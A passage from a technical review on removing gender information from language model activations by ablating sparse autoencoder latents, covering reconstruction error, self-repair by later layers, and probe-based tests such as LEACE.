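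They extrapolate these trends to wider SAEs and estimate that some linearly predictable error would remain at any width. They attribute this remaining error to the dense part. The tokens that smaller SAEs reconstructed worst were also the worst for larger ones, so if one SAE reconstructs a biography badly, a wider one is likely to as well.

The division into three parts assumes that a linear map cannot predict the error the SAE introduces. If it can predict some of this error, the method underestimates the introduced error and overestimates the dense part. To check the division, Engels and colleagues used an SAE's reconstructions as artificial activations. They added known amounts of noise either to the SAE's input, to imitate the dense part, or to its output, to imitate introduced error. Their estimates correlated with the corresponding amounts of noise at 0.98 and 0.90. The check did not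 work as expected when they built the artificial activations from random directions instead, so the method depends on activations having the right structure.

Engels and colleagues also trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The SAE for the unpredictable part left 59% of that part's variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its latents were somewhat harder to interpret. But adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, so discarding the unpredictable part as noise would make the predictions worse.

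#### Where a linear probe would find the attribute

An attribute that a linear probe can detect is more likely to be in the part of the error that is linearly predictable from the activation $x$. An ordinary least-squares fit leaves a residual that is uncorrelated with every coordinate of $x$, and therefore with any linear score $p \cdot x$. If gender were exactly a linear function of the activation, this residual would have the same average for women and men, and a linear probe could not detect gender in it.

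Gender labels are only approximately linear in the activation, so some gender difference can remain in the unpredictable part of the error. The fit must also use the same kind of text as the probe, and Engels and colleagues used general text rather than biographies. A nonlinear classifier might also find gender in the unpredictable part. Still, the argument suggests that when an SAE has less linearly predictable error, linear probes should recover less information from that error.

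### Concepts that training neglects

Zehavi and colleagues offer a reason why some concepts remain unlearned. They treat an activation as a sum of concept components $m_j$ and define the energy of a concept as its average squared length, $E_j = \mathbb{E}\,\|m_j\|_2^2$. If $C_j$ is the share of that energy that the SAE captures, the reconstruction loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \sum_j E_j\,(1 - C_j).$$

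Capturing a further share $\Delta C_j$ of a concept with energy $E_j$ lowers the loss by $E_j\,\Delta C_j$, so the same share lowers the loss more when the concept has high energy. For example, a component of length 1 that occurs on 2% of tokens has an energy of 0.02, while one of length 5 that occurs on 20% of tokens has an energy of 5. Capturing one more percent of the second lowers the loss by 0.05, more than capturing all of the first. The SAE may leave a neglected concept in the error or blend it into broader latents.

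The formula assumes that the components average zero and are uncorrelated. Gender and profession are correlated in many texts, so an SAE could capture some gender information while learning to represent professions. Zehavi and colleagues also say that their argument describes an incentive and does not prove that a trained SAE must miss low-energy concepts. An SAE with enough latents can learn both components in the example.

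One experiment on a Qwen model used questions and answers about authors. The three strongest directions in the background text had about 329 times as much energy as the three strongest directions left in the text about the authors to be forgotten, once the background directions had been removed from that text. Removing them lowers the energy of the remaining text by design, but the gap was far larger than when the same data were split at random. Massive activations might explain part of the gap, since Delisle and Tan found that a single direction held 99.9% of the variance in the middle of another Qwen model.

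Information about a single author is a much narrower target than gender. Gendered pronouns are common and SAEs learn latents for them, so the energy argument applies more to the faint or unusual parts of gender. Zehavi and colleagues address the problem by training SAEs both to reconstruct activations and to separate a target from background text. This may put more of the target into latents that they can subtract, but whatever the SAEs fail to reconstruct stays in the activation.

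### SAEs trained on narrower text

Training the SAE on text where neglected concepts are common can also bring them into the dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, using layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. These SAEs explained about 15 to 20% more variance than the corresponding Gemma Scope SAEs.

The remaining error was also less linearly predictable in Gemma-2-9B. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that their SAEs had learned much of the linear structure that general SAEs miss. This should reduce leakage through the error, by the argument about linear probes above, but reconstruction error on medical text doesn't measure how detectable an attribute is. An SAE trained on clinical questions may also reconstruct biographies poorly.

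Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, applied a specialised SAE to gender. They started with general SAEs for Pythia-70M and used five biographies from *Bias in Bios* to retrieve 8 million tokens of similar text from the model's training data. After training the SAEs further on this text, they repeated the professor-and-nurse experiment, using gender labels to choose which latents to ablate. The profession classifier's accuracy on its worst group was 12.5% higher with the specialised SAEs.

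The improvement may have come from some gender information moving out of the error and into latents that could be ablated. It could also have come from latents that separate gender from profession more cleanly, even if the error contains as much gender information as before. Worst-group accuracy measures what the classifier relies on, so it cannot distinguish these explanations.

Muhamed and colleagues also tested a training loss that gives more weight to badly reconstructed examples. For $N$ examples with losses $L_n$, it is

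$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{1}{t}\,\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_n}\right).$$

This loss is close to the ordinary average when $t$ is near zero, and the examples with the largest errors dominate it when $t$ is large. It should help with rare concepts that cause a large error when they occur. It would still give little weight to a concept that adds little to the error on any example, so it does not solve the low-energy problem.

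### An edit that works better without the error

SAEBench contains one direct comparison between keeping and dropping the error, in its RAVEL test. The test measures whether one fact about an entity can be changed while others are preserved, for example whether the model can be made to treat Paris as a city in Japan whose people still speak French. Karvonen and colleagues train a mask that selects latents, copy those latents' activations from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and pass the result to the rest of the model. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how well the other facts are preserved.

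Adding back the error for "Paris" often lowered this score by about 0.02. The score is the average of two measures, so their sum must have fallen by about 0.04. Karvonen and colleagues report that the measure of intended changes fell, as expected if the error contained information that Paris is in France, because the restored error would still favour France while the new latents favoured Japan.

However, the evidence is weak. The effect is small compared with the 0.87 that a supervised method scored. The error also comes from the original "Paris" activation, so it may not match the edited latents even if it contains nothing about France. The test also measures the model's answers rather than how much a probe could read.

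### A behaviour that stops with the error in place

Marks and colleagues found something that seems to point the other way. They studied how Pythia-70M chooses between singular and plural verbs, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb that follows has to agree with "athlete". Fewer than 100 latents and error terms were enough to account for most of the model's performance. To test whether these were also necessary, they replaced them with their average values and measured

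$$\frac{m(\text{rest of the model}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\varnothing)} ,$$

where $m$ is the model's average preference for the correct verb and $\varnothing$ is the model with every latent and error term set to its average. A value of 0 means that the rest of the model does no better than a model without information about the particular sentence.

Replacing a few of the most important latents eliminated the model's performance on the task, even when all error terms stayed in place. Getting the same effect with individual neurons required replacing hundreds of them. The information in the error terms was therefore not enough to keep the model choosing the right verb.

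This is compatible with the finding that removing the residual stream's errors disrupts the model. The model may need the errors to process a sentence at all, but depend on a few latents for the number of the subject. The errors might also contain that number in a form that later layers barely use, so a probe could read it from an error that has almost no influence on the verb. Because the measure is an average preference, the errors may also still have favoured the right verb while latents favouring the wrong one cancelled their effect.

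The facts involved also differ in how often they matter. Every English sentence in the present tense uses grammatical number, so learning it helps an SAE reconstruct many texts. Which country a city belongs to matters in far fewer texts, so by the energy argument, more of the information about Paris should remain in the error. Gender probably lies between these cases, with common pronouns resembling grammatical number and uncommon names or titles resembling facts about cities. The experiment on verbs therefore makes it less likely that errors alone could drive a gender-biased output, but it is weak evidence about whether a probe could detect gender in them.

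### Testing the error directly

The simplest test is to train a gender probe on $\varepsilon$ alone. This requires labelled biographies and a stored error for each, but no change to the model. If the probe does better than guessing on new biographies, the error contains gender information.

A positive result does not measure how much of this information remains readable in the ablated activation, because the latents and the error contribute separately to the gap between the groups in the accounting identity, and their contributions can have opposite signs. If the unselected latents contribute 0.4 to a probe's gap and the error contributes −0.4, the ablated activation has no gap along that probe. The error alone still has a gap of −0.4, and removing the error would leave the latents' gap of 0.4.

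A second test compares three versions of the same ablation, with a new probe trained on each. The first version keeps the error, and the second drops it. The third keeps the error but removes its component along $d$, the unit vector pointing from the men's average error to the women's.

| Version | Activation after ablation | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Error kept | $x - \sum_{i \in S} f_i v_i$ | Any gender information in the error remains |
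| Error dropped | $\hat{x} - \sum_{i \in S} f_i v_i$ | Later layers lose everything else the error carried |
| Error cleaned | $x - \sum_{i \in S} f_i v_i - (\varepsilon \cdot d)\,d$ | Requires gender labels; also removes other information along $d$ |

Cleaning gives the two groups the same average error, so no linear probe can detect gender from the error alone. This holds exactly for the biographies used to estimate $d$ and approximately for new ones.

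Dropping the error can also mislead as a test, because it removes noise along with part of the gap between the groups. In the earlier worked example, the latents left a gap of 0.5 after the ablation and the error added 0.4, giving the probe an accuracy of about 67%. Dropping the error reduces the gap to 0.5, but if it also halves the standard deviation within each group, accuracy rises to 69%. Cleaning removes the difference between the groups' average errors and leaves most of the noise in place, so it gives a clearer estimate of how much the error contributes.

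The damage from dropping the error matters only if later layers process the activation. A classifier that reads the activation directly avoids this damage, although it could still lose information about profession. SCR and TPP use such classifiers on stored activations, without running the language model again. In SAEBench, an SCR evaluation takes about six minutes per SAE on a single graphics card, after 22 minutes of preparation, so repeating it without the error would take little time. If later layers use the activation, a researcher also has to measure how much each version harms the model's predictions.

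Cleaning is less attractive as a permanent fix because it needs the balanced biographies that ablating latents was meant to make unnecessary. Without them, $d$ would mix gender and profession. If all the women were nurses and all the men were professors, for example, the difference between their average errors would also reflect profession. A researcher with suitable labels could apply the same projection to the whole activation and might not need the SAE.

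None of the experiments in this section trained a gender probe on the error or compared the three versions. RAVEL compares two of them, but to study edits to facts rather than leakage. For the 55 latents that Marks and colleagues ablated, comparing all three would show whether any remaining gender information was in the error, where ablating more latents could not have removed it.

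## How later layers can restore a removed attribute

After an ablation, the model runs its remaining layers on the changed activation. A few layers later, gender may be easier to read than it was just after the edit, or it may affect the output more than expected. Later layers cannot recreate gender from nothing, although this downstream recovery can make it look as though they had.

### The limit set by information theory

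McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the residual stream at token position $t$ after layer $l$ as

$$z_t^l = z_t^{l-1} + a_t^l + m_t^l .$$

The layer computes the attention output $a_t^l$ from the previous layer's stream at positions up to $t$, and the feed-forward output $m_t^l$ from the stream at position $t$ alone. It has no other input. Let $A$ be the attribute, $X'$ the ablated activations at all positions, and $Y$ anything the model computes from them later. Since $Y$ is a function of $X'$, the data-processing inequality gives

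$$I(A;Y) \le I(A;X').$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which is zero exactly when two quantities are independent. If $X'$ carried no information about gender, no later activation could carry any. Recovery therefore means that some information about gender remained in $X'$ and became easier to read or more influential. The argument holds only if $X'$ covers the whole residual stream, so it does not apply to edits of only the last token or of one feed-forward block's output.

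The inequality limits the amount of information in later layers, but those layers can still make the information easier for a probe to read. In the earlier example, the men's activations lay near 0 and the women's near 2 or −2, so a linear probe could not separate the groups. Two neurons in the next layer can compute the activation's distance from 0, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$. A linear probe on that sum separates the groups perfectly, even though the sum contains no more information than $z$.

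Something similar can happen with real biographies. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a method that removes everything a linear probe could use to detect an attribute, while changing the activations as little as possible. After the method removed gender from the last layer of BERT, an older language model, new linear classifiers could only guess gender. The difference in how often a profession classifier recognised women and men in the same profession also fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but it rose to 0.158 when the classifier was refitted on the erased activations. This may be because the method equalises the averages over all women and all men, while women and men within a profession can still differ.

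*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested whether later layers of BERT restore a removed attribute. It removed a word's part of speech from one layer by repeatedly training a linear classifier and projecting out the directions it used, then trained new probes on every later layer. After a removal from any of the first seven layers, these probes scored only 5.7 to 12.7 percentage points lower than probes on the unedited model. The gap was 16.6 to 46.4 points after removals from higher layers, perhaps because later removals left fewer layers to make the information linearly readable again.

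### Normalisation

Before each attention or feed-forward block reads the residual stream, the model rescales the stream by its overall size. A common version, which McGrath and colleagues' model uses, is

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(z) = \frac{z}{\sigma(z)}\,G, \qquad \sigma(z) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^d z_i^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates and $G$ is a learned diagonal matrix. An ablation usually makes the vector shorter, so the division enlarges whatever is left. If the removed part is orthogonal to the rest and holds a share $q$ of the squared length, the enlargement is $1/\sqrt{1-q}$. That is only 1.03 for a share of 5%, but 1.41 for a share of one half.

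A uniform enlargement does not help a fresh probe, because it scales the signal and the noise equally. It can matter for the output. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads, which are the parallel units of an attention layer. They measured a head's direct effect, meaning what its output adds to the score (the logit) of the correct next token without passing through other components. If $S$ and $S'$ are the final normalisation factors before and after the ablation, and nothing else responds, the logit changes by

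$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

Suppose the original logit is 10, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% change in scale offsets 38% of the loss because it multiplies every remaining contribution to the correct token's logit.

When Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one head in Pythia-160M with its output on unrelated text, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of the tokens they examined. When they set the head's output to zero instead, the ratio was above 1 on all of them. On average across many layers and models, normalisation could make up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication.

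One can test whether normalisation restores the attribute by holding every normalisation factor at its value from the unablated run. If the attribute's influence on the output then falls, normalisation was enlarging what remained of the attribute after ablation.

### Attention to unedited positions

Attention in later layers can copy gender information from any position where the ablation left it in place. Many experiments edit only one position. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) subtracts a latent's contribution at every token, so attention can't copy that contribution from another position, but it can still copy gender information carried by other latents.

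*Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) illustrates how much information about an attribute can remain at other token positions. It used adversarial training, rather than an SAE, to make the gender recorded in health records harder to read from a model's activation at the last token. Probes on that activation then scored lower, but still well above chance. Probes on the average activation over all tokens scored between 0.995 and 0.997, where guessing scores 0.5. A later layer that attended to the earlier tokens could have restored the information about gender at the last one.

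Attention can also combine traces of an attribute that are too weak to detect reliably at any single token. Suppose an ablation leaves a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between women's and men's texts at each of 100 tokens. A probe on one token is right 54% of the time. If the noise is independent across tokens, an attention head that averages them produces a difference of $0.2\sqrt{100} = 2$ standard deviations, and a probe on its output is right 84% of the time. An ablation can therefore look nearly complete at each token while gender remains easy to detect at the position where the head writes its output.

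Erasing an attribute at its source and at its destination, one layer at a time, can show when it moves between them. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) did this for subjects and verbs. Erasing number at the noun harmed the model's choice of verb form only up to the eighth layer, while erasing it at the verb's position did so only after the ninth. So the noun's number had mostly reached the verb by about layer 8, although the method cannot pinpoint the layers exactly, as the paper acknowledges. An ablation of gender likewise has to come before the transfer if it is applied at the pronoun, and after the transfer if it is applied at the final token.

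An attribute can also survive ablation when the SAE covers only the output of one attention or feed-forward block. Ablating the SAE's latents removes what that block adds to the residual stream, but not what earlier layers added.

### Inference from correlated content

An ablation may remove the "female" direction at every position but leave the word "Mary" recognisable. If a later feed-forward block has neurons that respond to women's names by adding the "female" direction, the block will restore it.

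*It's How You Ask* (2026) used linear probes to measure how well two such cues can be detected in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using activations averaged over each message. The probes detected whether a message's wording was associated with women or with men with up to 0.988 accuracy, and accuracy stayed above 0.960 through the last layer. They detected the gender of the name signed at the end less well, with accuracy peaking at 0.717 at layer 5 and ranging from 0.61 to 0.68 in most later layers. Ablating pronoun latents would not remove the wording cue. These results show that the activations contain information from which the model could infer the removed attribute again, but not that the model does so.

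The part-of-speech experiment gives some evidence that models do this. The strong recovery after early removals occurred when BERT could see the word. When a mask token replaced the word, removing part of speech from the second layer kept probes on later layers at 32.7 to 42.1% accuracy. After the category is erased, a model can still infer that a visible word such as "table" is a noun, but it has to infer a masked word's category from context. *Amnesic Probing* warns against comparing the numbers from the two settings directly, partly because the removals differed in size.

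Researchers could test the same idea for gender by replacing names and other suspected cues in the input with neutral ones. If later layers no longer restore gender after the ablation, they were restoring it from those cues.

SAEs at later layers could help distinguish this route from attention. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) traced where latents in Gemma 2 2B come from. For each latent in a layer's residual stream, they looked for the most similar decoder direction in the previous layer's stream, the attention output and the feed-forward output. A latent that resembles one in the previous stream has probably been carried over, while one that resembles only a feed-forward latent is probably new at that layer. Few latents were new after about layer 18.

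Researchers also removed earlier latents to see whether the later ones switched off. Choosing the most similar predecessor worked much better than choosing at random among the five most similar, so similarity is some evidence of a causal link. For gender, one could ablate the "female" latents at one layer and check which gender latents are active some layers later. If attention outputs supply them, the attribute came from elsewhere in the text. If feed-forward outputs supply them, the layer computed the attribute from content at the same position, although attention may have brought that content there earlier.

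### From the Hydra effect to anti-erasure

Some model components normally reduce the effect of others. Ablating a signal also removes this reduction, so the output changes less than the size of the signal would suggest. Researchers first encountered this effect under the name "self-repair."

McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements, such as which sport an athlete plays. They ablated an attention layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each layer added to the logit of the model's preferred answer. When they ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more. They called this the Hydra effect. Several late feed-forward layers that had been lowering the same logit also lowered it less after the ablation. McGrath and colleagues could not tell whether layer 20 only made up for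 the lost effect on the answer or also replaced information that other layers needed.

Rushing and Nanda extended the work to single heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Part of self-repair comes from the normalisation effect above, and another part comes from what they call anti-erasure. For example, a head might add $x$ to a logit while a later neuron that reads the head's output subtracts $0.7x$, for a net effect of $0.3x$. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by $0.3x$ instead of $x$.

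Self-repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token, as did the neurons responsible. For one head in Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten that contributed most to self-repair on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was greatest. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single clear mechanism was unlikely.

Opposition between components is common even without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, a layer's contribution tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. This opposition was absent at the start of training and developed during it. It changed almost in proportion when they scaled the earlier layer's contribution up or down. When they removed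 that contribution entirely, the next layer tended to add some of it back, most strongly in early layers. They caution that such extreme edits put the model in states it never normally enters, and that this partial restoration may have a separate cause.

### Self-repair as a standing counterweight

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair does have a single explanation: the opposing components are always active, and an ablation only removes what they oppose.

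They asked four models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, all instruction-tuned) whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the asserted fact. In each model, one or two neurons, the core, accounted for 53 to 57% of the verdict. If a core neuron's activation is $a$ on a statement and $a'$ on its partner, with midpoint $m$ and difference $\Delta = a' - a$, then setting it to a value $v$ amounts to a dose of

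$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of 1 is the normal activation, and −1 is the partner's activation. A dose of 0 is the midpoint between them, where the neuron no longer distinguishes true from false.

At each dose, they measured how much of the verdict depended on a given later direction, such as the output of one neuron, by swapping in the activation it has on the partner statement. Between −1 and 1, this contribution followed an affine law, a straight line with a constant term:

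$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda .$$

If $\gamma_r$ is negative, direction $r$ is a counterweight, which opposes the core in proportion to the core's signal. If $\gamma_r$ is positive, $r$ is a relay, which passes the signal on. A backup that switched on only after the core was lost would produce a flat stretch followed by a rise.

Of 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 followed the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the threshold for significance. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error within 9% of each direction's range. One Gemma neuron's contribution rose from −2.1 to +3.9 as the core's signal weakened and then reversed. The neuron had the same slope in the unedited model, where it opposed the core's signal.

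Zero ablation gives different inputs different doses, which may also explain some of the noise in earlier studies. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −1.5. If the two activations are 5 and 4, setting it to zero gives a dose of −9, far outside the range where the line holds.

Rushing and Nanda attributed part of self-repair to normalisation, but it explained at most 4.5% of the response that Ahmad and colleagues checked. These results do not necessarily conflict, because deleting an output usually reduces the residual stream's norm, while swapping in a partner's activation may not.

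The law has a narrow scope. Ahmad and colleagues studied one task at one answer position, and they chose directions that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 is weak evidence about models in general. As an outside check, they tested GPT-2 Small on working out which person in a sentence receives something. Seven of the ten attention heads they could test followed the law, all as counterweights.

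### What counterweights mean for an ablated attribute

These self-repair experiments ablated layers, heads, neurons and similar directions in the model's weights. Applying their results to SAE latents is an inference, but a plausible one, because later components respond to the change in the residual stream regardless of which method produced it.

Zeroing a latent may even be milder than zeroing a neuron. If a "female" latent's activation is 2 in a woman's biography and 0 in the matching man's, zeroing it applies a dose of −1 to the woman's biography and leaves the man's unchanged. Later layers then receive the normal value for a man's biography, which is at the edge of the range where the affine law held.

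A counterweight partly offsets the ablation only if it opposes the ablated latents more strongly than the remaining gender signals. Suppose the latents selected for ablation contribute 3 units to the difference between the outputs for women's and men's biographies, and everything else contributes 1. A counterweight that responds only to the selected latents subtracts 0.7 for each of their units, or 2.1 in total. The difference in the output is therefore 4 − 2.1 = 1.9 before the ablation and 1 after. The ablation removes 75% of the gender signal entering the later layers, but the output keeps 53% of its dependence on gender. If the counterweight opposed all gender signals equally, the difference would fall from 1.2 to 0.3, and the output would keep only 25%.

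If the other sources contributed nothing, the difference after the ablation would be zero in either case, as the information limit requires. Likewise, in the affine law, the core no longer distinguishes the two classes at a dose of 0, so any distinction that a later direction still makes must come through other routes.

One could look for later components that counteract the gender signal by removing a quarter, a half, three quarters and then all of the selected latents' activation, and measuring each component's contribution to the signal each time. If that contribution, plotted against the activation that remains, forms a straight line with a negative slope, this would suggest that the component counteracts gender even when nothing is ablated.

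Later layers do not always restore what ablation removes. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) ablated latents that serve tasks a model learns from examples in its prompt. The ablations kept the reconstruction error and changed only the final position. In one case, zeroing nine latents cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while zeroing similarly active random latents left it at 93.6% on average. Accuracy fell in all twelve combinations of task and SAE design. The model may already have gathered the information it needed into these latents by the final position, with too few layers left to gather it again.

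### Cutting a cue at its source

The most relevant evidence on where to ablate gender comes from a reanalysis of SHIFT, the professor-and-nurse experiment. Of the 55 latents that Marks and colleagues ablated in Pythia-70M, ten belong to the SAE on the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before any layer processes them. The reanalysis ablated these ten and the other 45 separately. The last column below is calculated from the other two, assuming the four groups of professors and nurses are equally large.

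| Latents ablated | Profession accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group | Average of the other three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 embedding latents | 85.6% | 72.3% | 90.0% |
| 45 other latents | 84.0% | 58.5% | 92.5% |
| All 55 | 88.5% | 76.0% | 92.7% |

The two partial ablations give similar overall accuracy. In the worst group, accuracy is almost 14 points higher when the ten embedding latents are ablated than when the other 45 are, and ablating all 55 adds only another 3.7 points.

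This is expected if recovery matters. At the embeddings, a latent for "she" holds the cue before attention has copied it or a later layer has combined it with other information. Removing the latent there keeps the cue out of everything computed afterwards. If the embeddings are left intact, the cue enters the first layer at full strength and can reach the classifier through any latent that is not among the 45.

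The result does not prove that recovery took place. The ten embedding latents may carry more of the gender signal that the classifier uses, or the 45 may be an incomplete set at their own layers, and either would produce the same table. The figures also measure reliance, not leakage.

The reanalysis also tried a method without the SAE. It deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained a new classifier on the biased set. Using activations after an early layer of Pythia-70M, the classifier reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% in the worst group, better than SHIFT without retraining. At layer 4, which Marks and colleagues used, the same procedure reached only 86.5% overall. Profession is still readable at layer 4, where the oracle reached 93%, so the later layer may have made the remaining cues to gender, such as first names, easier to use. Nobody has tested this explanation,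 and it rests on one comparison in one small model.

For another model, a classifier needed only the average of the embeddings, which contains no information about word order or context. After gendered words were deleted, it reached 92.7% on balanced biographies despite its biased training set. The reanalysis uses such results to argue that the task is too simple to validate SHIFT. It does not conclude that the method itself is bad, and it suggests trying SHIFT on properties that a model has to work out, such as whether a statement is deceptive.

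Ablating at the embeddings does little to remove such properties, because no single word carries them. The same is true of some cues to gender. In "gave birth to two sons", the words "gave" and "birth" are each common in texts about men. Something like "female" appears in the model's activations only after later layers combine the two words, so an ablation at the embeddings comes too early to remove it.

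The alternative is to edit at every layer, which *LEACE* calls concept scrubbing. The procedure fits an eraser at the first layer, applies it, runs the next layer on the result, fits an eraser there, and continues through the last layer. It fits them in this order because an edit at one layer changes the activations at all later ones, so erasers fitted separately on the unedited model may miss part of the attribute when applied together.

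Erasing part of speech this way raised the loss of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. In the largest Pythia model, the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20, worse than the 2.66 of a baseline that predicts tokens from their frequency alone. Gender matters to far fewer predictions than part of speech does, so erasing it should raise the loss less. With SAE latents, the same approach would require an SAE at every layer and a new selection of latents after each edit, because a selection made on the intact model would miss latents that become important only after earlier ones are removed.

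## Measuring what is left with probes

Some gender information may survive the ablation even when a researcher chooses the latents and layer carefully. Researchers usually look for it with probes. The result depends on when they train the probe, what kind of classifier it is and which activations it uses. The table lists the tests roughly in order from weaker to stronger evidence of removal.

| Test after the ablation | What a score above chance establishes | What a score at chance leaves open |
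|---|---|---|
| Fixed probe, trained before the ablation | The old direction and threshold still separate women from men | Another threshold or direction may separate them |
| Fresh linear probe | Some weighted sum of the coordinates separates them | A nonlinear classifier may separate them |
| Fresh nonlinear probe | A small neural network can separate them | A larger network, or one with more training data, may do better |
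| Fresh probes at later layers | Gender is readable where later computation takes place | Earlier layers may hold it in a less readable form |
| Fresh probes on other tokens or averages of tokens | Gender is readable outside the vector tested first | Combinations of positions that nobody tested may reveal it |

### A threshold set before the ablation

In the first worked example, an ablation lowered the women's scores by 3.1 and left the men's unchanged, so the averages went from 2 and −2 to −1.1 and −2. The old threshold of 0 then gave an accuracy of $\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi(-1.1) + \Phi(2)\right]$, or about 56%, while a threshold at the new midpoint gave about 67%. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen woman's biography scores higher than a randomly chosen man's, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After the ablation,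 the AUROC is $\Phi(0.9/\sqrt{2})$, or about 0.74.

| Subtracted from women's scores | Gap left | Accuracy, old threshold | Accuracy, best new threshold | AUROC of the old score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 0.998 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 73.9% | 84.1% | 0.921 |
| 3.1 | 0.9 | 55.6% | 67.4% | 0.738 |
| 4.0 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.500 |
| 5.0 | −1.0 | 48.9% | 69.1% | 0.240 |

In the last row, the edit overcorrects, and women now score a full standard deviation below men. A new probe gets 69.1% right by reversing the sign, even though the 48.9% accuracy looks like complete removal.

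Edits that push latents below zero make this more likely. *ESSI* (2026) describes such an edit for an image generator, in which the chosen latents are multiplied by a negative or zero factor. It uses the weakest edit strength at which a probe trained before the edit detects the concept in at most 5% of the test activations. Activations can meet that condition by moving far past the probe's threshold, with the concept still readable from them in reversed sign, so the 5% rule would be misleading as a test of what the activations contain. This matters little for *ESSI*, which aims to stop the generator from drawing the concept and bases its final measurements on the generated images.

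The table also shows that a leakage percentage means little unless the measure is stated. Subtracting 3.1 leaves 22.5% of the gap, 36% of the probe's accuracy above chance and 48% of its AUROC above chance.

AUROC doesn't depend on the old probe's threshold, but it still depends on the probe's direction. Suppose the two gender groups differ by 4 standard deviations along one direction and by 1.5 along another, with independent noise. Before the ablation, the best probe weights the two directions 4 to 1.5. If the ablation removes the whole difference along the first direction while other latents keep the noise there unchanged, the old probe still gives its largest weight to a direction that now contains only noise, and its AUROC is 0.65. A fresh probe gives that direction no weight and reaches an AUROC of 0.86. Its accuracy is 77%, compared with 60% for the old probe with a new threshold.

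### When every linear probe must fail

A newly trained linear probe can use any direction in activation space. "LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form" proves that such a probe can beat a constant guess unless the two groups have the same average activation. When the averages are equal, the activations have linear guardedness.

One direction of the proof takes a single line. If the averages are equal, any linear score $s$ has the same mean $m$ for women and for men. A convex loss $\ell$ is at least as large on average as it is at the average score, so

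$$\sum_{g \in \{F, M\}} P(g)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(s, g) \mid g\right] \;\ge\; \sum_{g \in \{F, M\}} P(g)\,\ell(m, g) .$$

The right-hand side is the loss from always answering $m$. Conversely, if the averages differ, an ordinary logistic regression with a small weight along their difference has a lower loss than any constant answer.

The theorem covers a probe's loss but not its accuracy. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women, and that 90% of the women score 1, the other 10% score −9, and every man scores 0. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression on the score does no better than ignoring it. Yet a threshold of 0.5 classifies 95% of the people correctly. A researcher who chooses directions and thresholds by accuracy can therefore detect gender in activations that meet the theorem's condition.

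To equalise the averages, LEACE needs gender labels. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the women's and men's average activations, $\mu$ the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance of all the activations. When $\Sigma$ is invertible and the attribute has two values, the erased activation is

$$x' = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta}\;\delta .$$

The fraction measures how far $x$ lies along the gender difference, giving less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot. LEACE then subtracts that multiple of $\delta$, which makes the two averages equal.

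Zeroing a set $S$ of latents changes the difference between the averages in another way:

$$\delta' = \delta - \sum_{i \in S} \left(\bar f_i^{\,F} - \bar f_i^{\,M}\right) v_i .$$

For $\delta'$ to be zero, the contributions of the chosen latents would have to add up to $\delta$ in every coordinate. Nothing in the procedure ensures this, since attribution scores consider only one probe's direction. A fresh linear probe with enough data should therefore nearly always find something. What matters is the size of the remainder. If the scores follow bell curves and both groups have the same covariance $\Sigma'_w$ after the ablation, the best linear probe has an accuracy of

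$$\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\delta'^\top (\Sigma'_w)^{-1}\,\delta'}\right).$$

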